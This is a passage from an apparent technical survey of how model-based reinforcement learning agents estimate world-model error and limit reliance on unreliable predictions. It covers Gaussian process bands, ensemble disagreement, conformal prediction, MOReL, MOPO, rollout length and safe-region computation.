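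The formula for σ uses the locations of the observations but not their values. Suppose the agent makes a second observation, at 1, and the length scale is still 1. The standard deviation halfway between the two observations falls from 0.47 to 0.17, whether the observed values are nearly equal or very different. A surprising value can widen the band only if the agent revises its kernel.

To turn σ into a limit on the error, the agent uses a band of μ(x) ± βσ(x). If the function is a draw from the Gaussian process, a β of 1.96 gives a band that contains the true value at any chosen point with 95% probability. Alternatively, the agent can assume a fixed function whose norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel, is at most B. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* shows that σ(x) is the largest error the prediction can have at x for any function with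 a norm of at most 1. With noise-free data, the error is therefore at most B × σ(x). In the example, with a tolerance of 0.5, the agent can trust its model out to 0.54 if B is 1, but only to 0.25 if B is 2.

Noise makes β larger. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives

β = B + (R/λ) × √(2 ln(1/δ))

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise level that the Gaussian process assumes, and δ is the permitted chance of failure for each side of the band. With B = 1, R = λ and δ = 0.05, β is about 3.4.

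That formula applies to one point fixed in advance and to observations whose locations don't depend on the noise. A planner searches many points, and a learning agent chooses where to go next based on what it has seen, so both need a band that holds at every point and after every observation. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) uses such a band to find acceptable drug doses. Apart from constant factors, this band replaces ln(1/δ) with γ + ln(1/δ), where γ is the most information the observations could give about the function. If γ is 10 and δ is 0.05, the second term of β roughly doubles. As *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) explains, measurements close together give less information than measurements whose values are uncorrelated under the kernel.

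*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) notes that the band would remain valid even if an adversary chose the function, provided the function's norm stays within its limit. But this guarantee requires someone to specify the kernel and the limit.

### What it means for an estimate to be calibrated

Error estimates are calibrated if the true values fall within the estimated ranges as often as predicted. For normally distributed errors, 68% should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two.

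Research on safe learning often uses "calibrated" in a much stronger sense. Berkenkamp and colleagues call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within βσ of the prediction for every state and action, and after any number of observations. A δ of 0.05 therefore allows at most a 5% chance that any point ever falls outside the band, rather than allowing 5% of the points to fall outside it.

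*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) still assumes this property and describes the assumption as very common in the literature. The property holds for functions of limited norm when the kernel is known. For neural networks, the paper says only that one-step predictions can be recalibrated, meaning adjusted after training to match observed errors.

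Calibration is also different from ranking situations by error. An estimate that gives every situation the same wide error band can be calibrated on average, but it doesn't show where the model is accurate. Another estimate might rank situations perfectly but make every error look ten times too small. An agent that compares those estimates with the error it can tolerate will draw the boundary much too far out.

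### Disagreement among networks

Most learned world models are neural networks, for which neither L nor the norm is usually known. A common substitute is the disagreement test from the opening section, which compares separately trained networks, usually with different random starting weights. For M networks with predictions f₁(s, a) to f_M(s, a), the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes their mean μ(s, a) as the prediction and defines disagreement as the average squared distance from it:

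u(s, a) = (1/M) × Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

If five networks predict that a robot will move 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 metres, the mean is 1.00 and the disagreement (the variance) is 0.005, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. Networks trained on plenty of data from a situation should make similar predictions there, but training does not force them to agree in unfamiliar situations. This is a reason to expect disagreement to rise with error, but no theorem guarantees that the error is within 7 centimetres, or within any fixed multiple of it.

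Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement between networks estimates the error of a published world model of a four-legged robot. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect ranking). But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the networks' predictions, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. Even for a single step, only 16% were. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps.

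Part of the shortfall comes from the design. The five networks share 89% of their parameters. The released code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them at each step, so their forecasts can't drift apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. In models he trained himself and tested on unseen data, fully separate networks reached 48% coverage, against 42% for networks with shared parts.

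These results come from one robot with one gait and a small dataset. Singh did not train a policy with the model, so the experiments can't show how much the poor scale would harm a robot's behaviour. A good ranking may be enough for a system that only needs to compare situations.

But disagreement can also fail to rank errors correctly away from the training data, where an agent needs the ranking most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five networks that predict visual features of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 under actions from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 under random actions. Vakalis then combined disagreement with a score for distance from the training data, which ranked errors slightly better in that family of models. With the same weighting of the two, the combination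 ranked errors slightly worse in two other families, where the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. A distance score that helps with one model may therefore be a poor guide for another. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement can even fall as the error grows in models that predict in a compressed internal representation.

Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it.

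### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from errors the model has actually made. It works with any model and makes no assumption about smoothness. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the simplest version, called split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the data in two and fit the model to one part.
2. Use the model to predict each of the n outcomes in the other part, and record the sizes of the errors.
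3. To miss at most a share α of future outcomes, sort the errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input x, predict the interval from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

With 99 held-out errors and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. The only assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. For 95% coverage, the agent needs at least 19 held-out cases. With fewer, the rank required for q exceeds the number of errors, and the interval becomes infinite.

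This version gives every input an interval of the same width, so it provides no boundary. To get a boundary, the agent can divide each held-out error by a local estimate such as ensemble disagreement, find q for these ratios, and multiply q by the disagreement at the new input. The ensemble then determines which inputs get wider intervals, and the conformal step corrects the overall scale.

Singh tried a similar correction, with a separate multiplier for each prediction length. On the published robot model, multipliers fitted to nine episodes brought one-standard-deviation coverage on the tenth close to the target at every length. Two-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps was 84%, below the 95% target, because large errors were more common than a normal distribution allows. For models tested on episodes they had never seen, the multipliers passed only 72 of 180 separate checks. Overall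 coverage at 100 steps was still good, at 67%, because many errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

### Why average coverage is not enough

The conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose prediction intervals have 95% coverage overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate. Suppose that 4% of a robot's moves are on ice. Intervals that contain 99% of its outcomes on dry floor and none on ice still have 95% coverage overall. A planner that rates the icy moves highly will choose them far more than 4% of the time, and the guarantee will no longer apply because the new moves are not exchangeable with the old ones.

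95% coverage at each input would be better, but no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at each input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. An agent has usually never observed the exact input x, and without a smoothness assumption it can't rule out a sudden jump there. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

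Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, under which coverage of 1 − α has to hold in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require overall coverage of 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, that means 99.5% overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they can't exceed 5% of it. The intervals may be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. More useful guarantees are possible when the groups are restricted in advance, for example to sets of patients who are similar by some measure.

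Conformal prediction avoids the smoothness assumption but gives no guarantee at each point. A Lipschitz bound or a Gaussian process gives one, but only if the agent knows L, or the kernel and B.

### Adjusting the intervals as conditions change

When conditions shift, even average coverage can fail. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, address this by adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each step, the method updates the miss rate it uses to set the next interval:

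αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size (not the noise level of the earlier formula), and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.01.

Whatever the data, the average miss rate after T steps differs from the target by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ), which is 17/T with these settings. The miss rate must therefore be between 3% and 37% after 100 steps, and between 18.3% and 21.7% after 1,000.

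Cao and Bansal used these settings to monitor their world models. When the car entered the slippery zone, the difference between predicted and observed states rose sharply, and the intervals widened in time for the car to steer away from an obstacle. Because the method compared predictions with outcomes, it detected what the ensemble had missed.

However, it can react only after an error has occurred, and the guarantee allows misses to cluster at the worst moment. Cao and Bansal also cap the width of their intervals, which weakens the guarantee. In their trials with a real robot arm, the guarantee allowed misses on up to 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks with time, and this bound held with only 75% probability.

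### Choosing the threshold

With a Gaussian process and an error tolerance κ, the agent can trust the model wherever βσ(x) ≤ κ. A higher β lowers the cut-off on σ, so the agent trusts the model in fewer places where it is wrong, but also rejects it in more places where it is right.

The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake. The formula in the opening section gives the permitted chance of being wrong from the ratio of loss to benefit. In the example with one observation at 0, suppose that the function really is a draw from the Gaussian process and that the model counts as wrong if its error exceeds 0.5. The cut-off and the edge of the trusted region then follow:

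| Loss compared with benefit | Permitted chance of being wrong | Cut-off on σ | Edge of trusted region, ℓ = 1 | Edge of trusted region, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| 19 times | 5% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

With a length scale of 1, the model has a 71% chance of being right at a distance of 0.5. An agent should trust it there if it would lose no more from a wrong prediction than it could gain from a right one. If it could lose 999 times as much, it should reject the prediction, even though the prediction is probably correct. Raising the threshold for trust makes the agent accept fewer wrong predictions but reject more correct ones. To reduce both mistakes, it needs more data or a better estimate of the model's error.

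A threshold on raw ensemble disagreement is harder to set because its units don't correspond to error. The agent has to compare disagreement with errors on held-out data, separately for each prediction length. In Singh's measurements, a level of disagreement that indicated an acceptable error at one step indicated an error nearly five times as large at 100 steps.

An agent at the edge of its trusted region also needs a margin, since its next state may differ from the prediction. Knuth and colleagues let their planner aim only for points inside the region whose distance from the edge is at least the region's error limit. In their one-dimensional example, this margin would be about 0.19.

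A strict threshold can reduce failures but keep a robot from finishing its task. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the world model's timing and observations, a rival safety system that treated every state with high disagreement as unsafe had the fewest failures of all the methods they compared. But it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled before finishing.

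## Excluding unreliable predictions or penalising them

An agent can learn a policy from rollouts, which are trajectories it generates with its own world model. It then needs much less real-world experience, but any rollout in which the model wrongly predicts a high return pushes the policy towards a mistake. To limit this, the training procedure can exclude predictions whose estimated error is too large (a hard cut-off), or it can keep them all and reduce each predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the estimated error.

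Two papers from 2020 developed these options for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. The agent can't collect new data to check a suspicious prediction or correct the errors in its model.

### MOReL: a halting state for unknown situations

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, as E3 and R-max do. A pair counts as known if the agent can guarantee that the model error there is at most α. No pair with a larger error is therefore classed as known, although some pairs with errors within α may be classed as unknown.

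The agent then plans in a modified model that matches the learned model for known pairs but sends every unknown pair to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives the lowest possible reward, −Rmax, at every step there. R-max does the opposite, treating untried actions optimistically.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that the modified model can't overestimate any policy by much. Unknown pairs add nothing to the overestimate, since nothing in the world is worse than HALT, and the simulation lemma limits the error in known pairs. If the agent knows how likely each starting state is, the predicted return exceeds the true return by at most

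2γRmax × α / (1 − γ)²

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.001, this equals 19.8, while returns range from −100 to 100.

However, the agent may miss a better policy that passes through unknown pairs. The resulting loss is at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. In the example, this limit is 73 if the policy reaches one at step 100, 1.3 if at step 500, and zero if it never does. Kidambi and colleagues also show that in the worst case no offline method can do much better.

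Nobody can compute the required guarantee for a neural network. The tested version instead uses four networks and marks a state-action pair as unknown when the largest difference between any two of their predictions exceeds a hand-tuned threshold, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

### MOPO: a penalty for estimated error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep every prediction but change the reward to

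r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) is the estimated model error and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The proof adds up the effects of the model's errors at each step. At each imagined step, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this difference can change the expected future return by at most the model error divided by 1 − γ. The discounted sum of these changes along the policy's imagined trajectories is exactly the gap between its predicted and true returns. If u is never below the true error and λ is γ/(1 − γ), the penalties add up to at least this gap, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return.

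With γ = 0.99, the theory sets λ to 99. An estimated error of 0.001 at every step lowers the return by 9.9, which is the gap the simulation lemma allows. An estimated error of 0.1 subtracts 9.9 from the reward in a single step, almost ten times the largest possible reward per step.

The learned policy also has a guaranteed minimum return. For each policy, Yu and colleagues take the true return and subtract 2λ times the total discounted estimated error along the policy's imagined trajectories. The learned policy's true return is at least the highest result. For example, if λ is 99, a policy with a return of 60 and a total error of 0.05 gives 50.1, and one with a return of 80 and a total error of 0.2 gives 40.4. The learned policy's return must then be at least 50.1. The policy that collected the data should have a small total error, so the learned policy should do about as well or better.

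In practice, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes the measure as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which means it can penalise accurate predictions of random outcomes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such methods now typically penalise disagreement between the networks.

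### What the two methods achieved

Both papers report results on D4RL, a benchmark built from recordings of simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, MOPO 36.6 and the best method without a world model 54.9. MOReL scored higher than MOPO on all eight datasets from two of the robots, but lower on all four from the third, HalfCheetah. These results don't isolate the effect of using a hard cut-off instead of a penalty, because the two methods also differ in their networks and in how they train the policy. Kidambi and colleagues also copied MOPO's scores from its paper.

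Experiments that remove the safeguard are more informative. Without HALT, Kidambi and colleagues' policies initially matched some earlier methods, but on three of the four robots they could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, learning stayed stable, and the predicted return never rose far above the true return.

Yu and colleagues used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle of 30 degrees, and rewarded it for doing so. Their method, MOPO, which includes the penalty, scored 2,531, slightly above the best recorded trajectory at 2,312. MBPO, a similar method without the penalty, scored 14.

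A penalty can also worsen results. On recordings of a hopping robot that were partly made by an expert, MOPO, which uses a penalty, scored 23.7. MBPO, which does not, scored 56.0 (with wide variation between runs), and plain imitation of the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data include expert behaviour.

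Neither excluding unreliable predictions nor penalising them makes up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on recordings of a random policy instead of a partly trained one, its return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on the hopping robot and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the four-legged one.

Researchers now use both algorithms mainly as points of comparison, but they still use the constructions behind them. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a different algorithm for training the policy, for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it leaves the trusted region, which is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero. Whether a reward of zero deters the agent from leaving depends on the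 task. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, ending early is better than carrying on, so the agent has a reason to head for the boundary.

### Shorter rollouts

A simpler protection is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, the method that MOPO builds on. MBPO starts each rollout from a state the agent has actually visited and continues for only k steps, so errors have little time to accumulate.

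Their theory relates k to the model's accuracy. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model error on the old data. In the first version of their bound, a further step improves the guarantee by at most ε_π and worsens it by ε_m + 2ε_π, in the same units. The best choice is therefore always k = 0, which means not using the model.

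This happens because the bound assumes that the model gets worse as fast as it possibly could when the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the actual deterioration and found that it was slower for models trained on more data. Their second bound uses the model error under the new policy, ε_m′. One more step after the first k is now worthwhile as long as

γ^k × ε_π > ε_m′

With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If ε_m′ is 0.1 or more, the best length is still zero. Janner and colleagues use this result to justify short rollouts in general, but their algorithm doesn't use it to calculate the rollout length k.

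A fixed length does not depend on where a rollout goes, so the 2024 method of Frauenknecht and colleagues ends each rollout when the networks disagree too much, with a maximum of 10 steps. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) raised the maximum to 100 with a method called Infoprop. The usual procedure picks one network at random for each step, so disagreement between networks adds randomness that builds up over the rollout. Infoprop merges the networks' predictions into one distribution and treats their disagreement as noise on a communication channel. It then calculates how much information about the real next state is lost to this noise.

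Frauenknecht and colleagues limit both the information lost in a single step and the total lost so far. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the losses on the agent's own recorded transitions. The limit on the total is 100 times the 1st percentile of those losses, which is the loss from about 100 very precise predictions.

Infoprop produced longer rollouts than earlier methods on every task in the main comparison except one, and its policies matched or outperformed those of the 2024 method. But learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, even though the imagined data were good. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the agent that estimates future returns overfitted. In their 2026 paper, they report that a small one-wheeled robot used Infoprop to learn to race after 11 minutes of real driving, and substantially outperformed a conventional controller.

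A percentile shows where the model is less certain than usual, but not whether the error is small enough for the task. Even if the model is poor throughout, about 99% of the recorded transitions will pass the test for any one state variable.

Stopping a rollout also has a different effect from sending it to HALT. When these methods stop a rollout, the imagined data end, and the agent relies on its own estimate of the return from that point on. They don't discourage the policy from approaching the boundary. This suits an agent that can go there and collect data, but gives little protection to one that can't do so safely.

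### One signal for filtering and exploration

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, added a hard filter to DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns a world model from images. DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely on rollouts in the model's compressed internal representation. The filter works as follows:

1. Five small networks predict the next observation, in encoded form, from the current state and action, and their disagreement serves as the error estimate.
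2. The method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of disagreement for each step of a rollout. It flags a state whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step.
3. It discards any rollout in which at least a quarter of the states have a flag. In a rollout of 16 steps, four flags are enough.
4. The policy learns from the remaining rollouts, with a reward equal to the predicted reward plus a multiple of the disagreement.

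Each step of a rollout has its own threshold because disagreement normally rises as the rollout gets longer, and a single threshold would tend to flag the later steps of ordinary rollouts. Separate thresholds worked better in a direct comparison. The rule in step 3 lets a rollout pass briefly through uncertain states.

The bonus in step 4 is MOPO's penalty with the opposite sign. A bonus makes sense here because the agent keeps collecting real data, so visiting an uncertain state can improve the model. On the driving task, the filter and the bonus each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, and the combination did best.

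That task takes place on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator. After 100,000 training steps, the results for the new method, DreamerV3 and the strongest rival, HarmonyDream, were:

| Method | Reward | Distance | Crash intensity | Crash intensity per metre | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 m | 2,449 | 6.3 | 1.29% |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 m | 3,128 | 7.3 | 0.87% |
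| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 m | 3,064 | 6.1 | 0.42% |

Liu and colleagues indicate that lower crash intensity is better, but they don't define the measure, give its unit, or say whether it is a total per episode or an average per crash. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) describes what is probably the same task, in which the car has 1,000 steps to drive as far as it can among 20 other vehicles without hitting them.

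Crash intensity rose by 25% and distance by 28%. If crash intensity is a total for the episode, as the per-metre figures in the table assume, then the new method and DreamerV3 have nearly equal crash intensity per metre. If it is an average for each crash, the crashes became 25% more severe, and the results don't show how many there were. Either way, the car earned more reward and drove farther, but the results don't show that it drove more safely. The lower braking figure doesn't show this either, because a car can brake less by driving smoothly or by failing to slow down for traffic.

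The method gives no strong reason to expect fewer crashes, because the filter removes unreliable rollouts whether they predict a high return or a collision. If collisions are rare in the data and the networks disagree about them, the filter could even remove some of the imagined crashes that would have helped the policy learn to avoid real ones.

The method also did well on other tasks. On six simulated control tasks it averaged 607.9, compared with 456.5 for DreamerV3 and 542.3 for HarmonyDream. It had the best score on four of those six tasks and on four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose the control tasks and games because DreamerV3 was weak on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

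They don't report how often the model was wrong about the flagged states. If disagreement followed a normal distribution, the filter would flag about 2.3% of states however accurate the model was. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can fall as error grows in models with a compressed representation, which is the kind DreamerV3 uses. The higher scores therefore show that the filter and the bonus help the agent learn, but not that the filter finds the boundary of the region where the model is accurate.

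### When a hard cut-off is better

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses MOReL's rule as a penalty that is zero up to the threshold and jumps to the maximum reward above it. MOReL and MOPO can produce different policies when a good route crosses a short uncertain stretch. Suppose the agent must take three steps with an estimated error of 0.02 to reach a region where it will earn 0.2 more per step. With γ = 0.99, the gain is worth about 20 and MOPO's penalty for the crossing is about 6, so the policy crosses. With a threshold of 0.01, MOReL sends the agent to HALT if it tries to cross, so the policy stays where it is. Yu and colleagues suggest that a possible advantage of the penalty is that it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return.

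Whether an agent should enter regions where its model is unreliable depends on the worst that could happen there. The agent can take the risk if a wrong prediction only wastes time, and a hard cut-off would then make it miss a good policy. But if a wrong prediction could destroy the robot, a penalty based on ordinary rewards is too small, because a high enough predicted return will always outweigh it.

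HALT has a similar weakness because its penalty is also finite. If returns range from −100 to 100, a 1% chance of reaching HALT lowers the expected return by at most 2, so the policy will accept that risk for any gain above 2. If the real loss were 10,000, the gain would have to exceed about 100 to justify the same risk. The designer therefore has to set the reward in HALT according to the worst real loss. A reward of −Rmax is enough only if the reward function already includes that loss.

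A hard cut-off also works with a less well-calibrated estimate than a penalty does. The estimate only has to rank situations correctly around the threshold, which the designer can set by comparing estimates with errors on held-out data. A penalty needs estimates of the right size everywhere. In Singh's measurements on a four-legged robot, disagreement ranked errors well but was several times too small. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is five times too small in one place and thirty times too small in another.

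Both methods fail if the ranking is wrong. They also fail when the networks agree on a wrong answer because none of them can represent the world, a problem that *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls model inadequacy.

A penalty usually guides learning better than a hard cut-off. The penalty changes gradually, so a small shift in policy towards more reliable predictions immediately raises the return. A hard cut-off makes all unknown pairs equally bad, so if all of a policy's rollouts end in HALT, their returns don't show which came closest to staying within the known pairs. This most affects planners that follow the slope of the predicted return, because the cut-off creates a step with no slope on either side. MOReL avoids much of this difficulty because it learns from the returns of whole sampled rollouts and can start from a policy that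 imitates the data and so mostly stays within known pairs.

A penalty applies even where the model is good enough. It pulls the policy towards the most predictable behaviour even when every option is within tolerance, which may be part of the reason MOPO did badly on the expert recordings. A hard cut-off leaves rewards inside the trusted region unchanged. When some errors would be ruinous and the estimates rank situations well, a designer can use HALT beyond a strict threshold and add a small penalty just inside it, so that rewards start to fall before the policy reaches the threshold.

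## Why an accurate prediction is not enough to make an action safe

An agent that has found where its world model is accurate might seem free to act there. But accuracy means only that the agent knows what will happen, and what will happen may be a disaster. Conversely, an agent can act safely on a poor prediction if every outcome that might follow is harmless. The icy grid from the opening section, where a sliding robot ends up three cells from where its model predicts, gives an example of each inaccurate case:

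| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | A robot crosses a dry floor and stops where the model predicts | A robot steps off a ledge, and the model predicts the fall exactly |
| Inaccurate prediction | A robot slides on ice, but every cell it could reach is open floor | A robot slides on the same ice and falls into a stairwell behind it |

More data can teach the model to predict accurately how the robot slides on the ice, but the step is still unsafe because the robot could slide into the stairwell.

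### Harmless now, harmful later

The ledge is an easy case because the harm follows the mistake at once. In other cases, the harm comes several steps later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the constraint of not touching the wall, but if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 125 metres to stop. A perfect model would predict the crash, but by then no action could prevent it.

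The agent therefore needs a region that it can stay in for ever. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define such a region as a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

1. Every state in the set meets the constraints.
2. For every state-action pair in the set, every next state that the model allows is also in the set, with at least one allowed action of its own.

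Wherever the agent lands, it has another action that keeps it inside. The model in this definition predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single state. The guarantee holds only if that set always contains the true next state.

The definition rules out an action if any possible outcome lies outside the region, however unlikely that outcome is. A high enough predicted return can outweigh the penalties in the previous section, but it cannot override this rule. The possible outcomes must also have limits, because if the noise in a system follows a normal distribution, almost any next state is possible and usually no useful region passes the test. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe two ways to deal with this. A designer can assume a bound on the disturbances and guarantee safety against all disturbances within it, or accept a small probability δ of failure.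 They consider the second option reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a self-driving car, because the rare events it leaves out may be the ones that matter most.

Many regions can satisfy the definition, and some are useless. In a building where nothing else moves, a robot that stands still will never hit anything. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A designer wants the largest safe region, which is the union of all regions that satisfy the definition.

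The shape of the set of safe states depends on more than position. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes this set for a simulated car on a small race track. The faster the car moves, the farther it must stay from the edge of the track to be safe. The constraints also require a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second, so the car can't stay safe by stopping and must always have a way to keep driving.

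### Finding the safe region by elimination

A small example shows how to compute the region. A cart runs on a track with six positions. The track is level at positions 1 and 2, slopes downhill from position 3, and ends in a drop at position 6. Only position 6 breaks the constraint. The agent can drive the cart forward or in reverse, but at positions 4 and 5 the slope is so steep that the cart slides down even in reverse. The agent has never tried to reverse at position 3, so its model allows two outcomes for that action.

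| Position | Back leads to | Forward leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (a buffer stops the cart) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

The calculation starts with positions 1 to 5, which all meet the constraint. Each round removes the positions from which every action could lead outside the remaining set.

1. Position 5 goes, because both actions lead to the drop.
2. Position 4 goes, because its actions lead to 5 and 6.
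3. Position 3 goes, because going forward leads to 4 and reversing might.
4. Position 2 stays, because reversing leads to 1, and position 1 stays as well. Nothing changes in this round, so the calculation ends.

The safe region consists of positions 1 and 2. The agent may go either way at position 1 but may only reverse at position 2.

This procedure always finds the largest region that satisfies the definition, because it never removes a state from any such region. Before the first such removal, every state in the region would still be there, so the state about to be removed would have an action whose possible outcomes all remained. The procedure doesn't remove states that have such an action.

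The model predicts the step from 3 to 4 perfectly, and position 4 is harmless in itself, but from there the cart goes over the edge within two steps whatever the agent does. If the agent learned that reversing at position 3 leads to 2, the region would grow to include position 3, but no amount of data could add position 4. The agent doesn't always need to resolve its uncertainty. If reversing at position 3 could lead only to 1 or 2, position 3 would already be safe, even if the agent didn't know which would happen.

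Yang and colleagues do the same calculation but give each state-action pair a score of γ^N, where γ is a number below 1 and N is the number of steps before the agent breaks a constraint. They assume that the agent acts as well as it can and that every uncertain transition turns out as badly as the model allows. If γ is 0.9, either action at position 5 scores 0.9, reversing at position 4 scores 0.81, and either action at position 3 scores 0.73. The three allowed actions score zero because N is infinite. A score of zero therefore marks the safe region, and outside it a higher score means that fewer steps remain before the agent breaks a constraint.

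### Working outward from a safe start

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, start with a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe and expand it, whereas elimination starts with every permitted state and narrows the set. In their setting, each action in a given state has one fixed outcome, but the agent doesn't know it in advance. They count a state as safe if the agent can be certain of getting back to the starting set, and an action as safe if all its possible outcomes are safe.

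To find the possible outcomes, they assume that outcomes are Lipschitz continuous, as Knuth and colleagues assume of a model's error. Suppose the agent has seen action a′ in state s′ lead to s″. The outcome of action a in state s must then lie within

Lₛ × d(s, s′) + Lₐ × d(a, a′)

of s″, where d measures distance and Lₛ and Lₐ are Lipschitz constants for states and actions. Each recorded transition limits the outcome in this way, and only the states within all the limits are possible. The algorithm adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the current region, then repeats the step with the larger region until nothing changes.

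In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3. Beyond that, mud gets steadily thicker and shortens the robot's jumps, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move. The starting set is the firm ground, and Lₛ is 3.

Suppose the robot knows that a jump of −3 from position 3 takes it to 0, and that a jump of +3 from −3 does too. It has never tried the −3 jump from 3.6. Since 3.6 is 0.6 away from 3, the assumptions imply that the robot would land within 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of 0. That whole range is firm ground, so position 3.6 is safe. The robot would actually land at 0.9, so a prediction of 0 would be wrong, but no error the assumptions allow would take it off firm ground.

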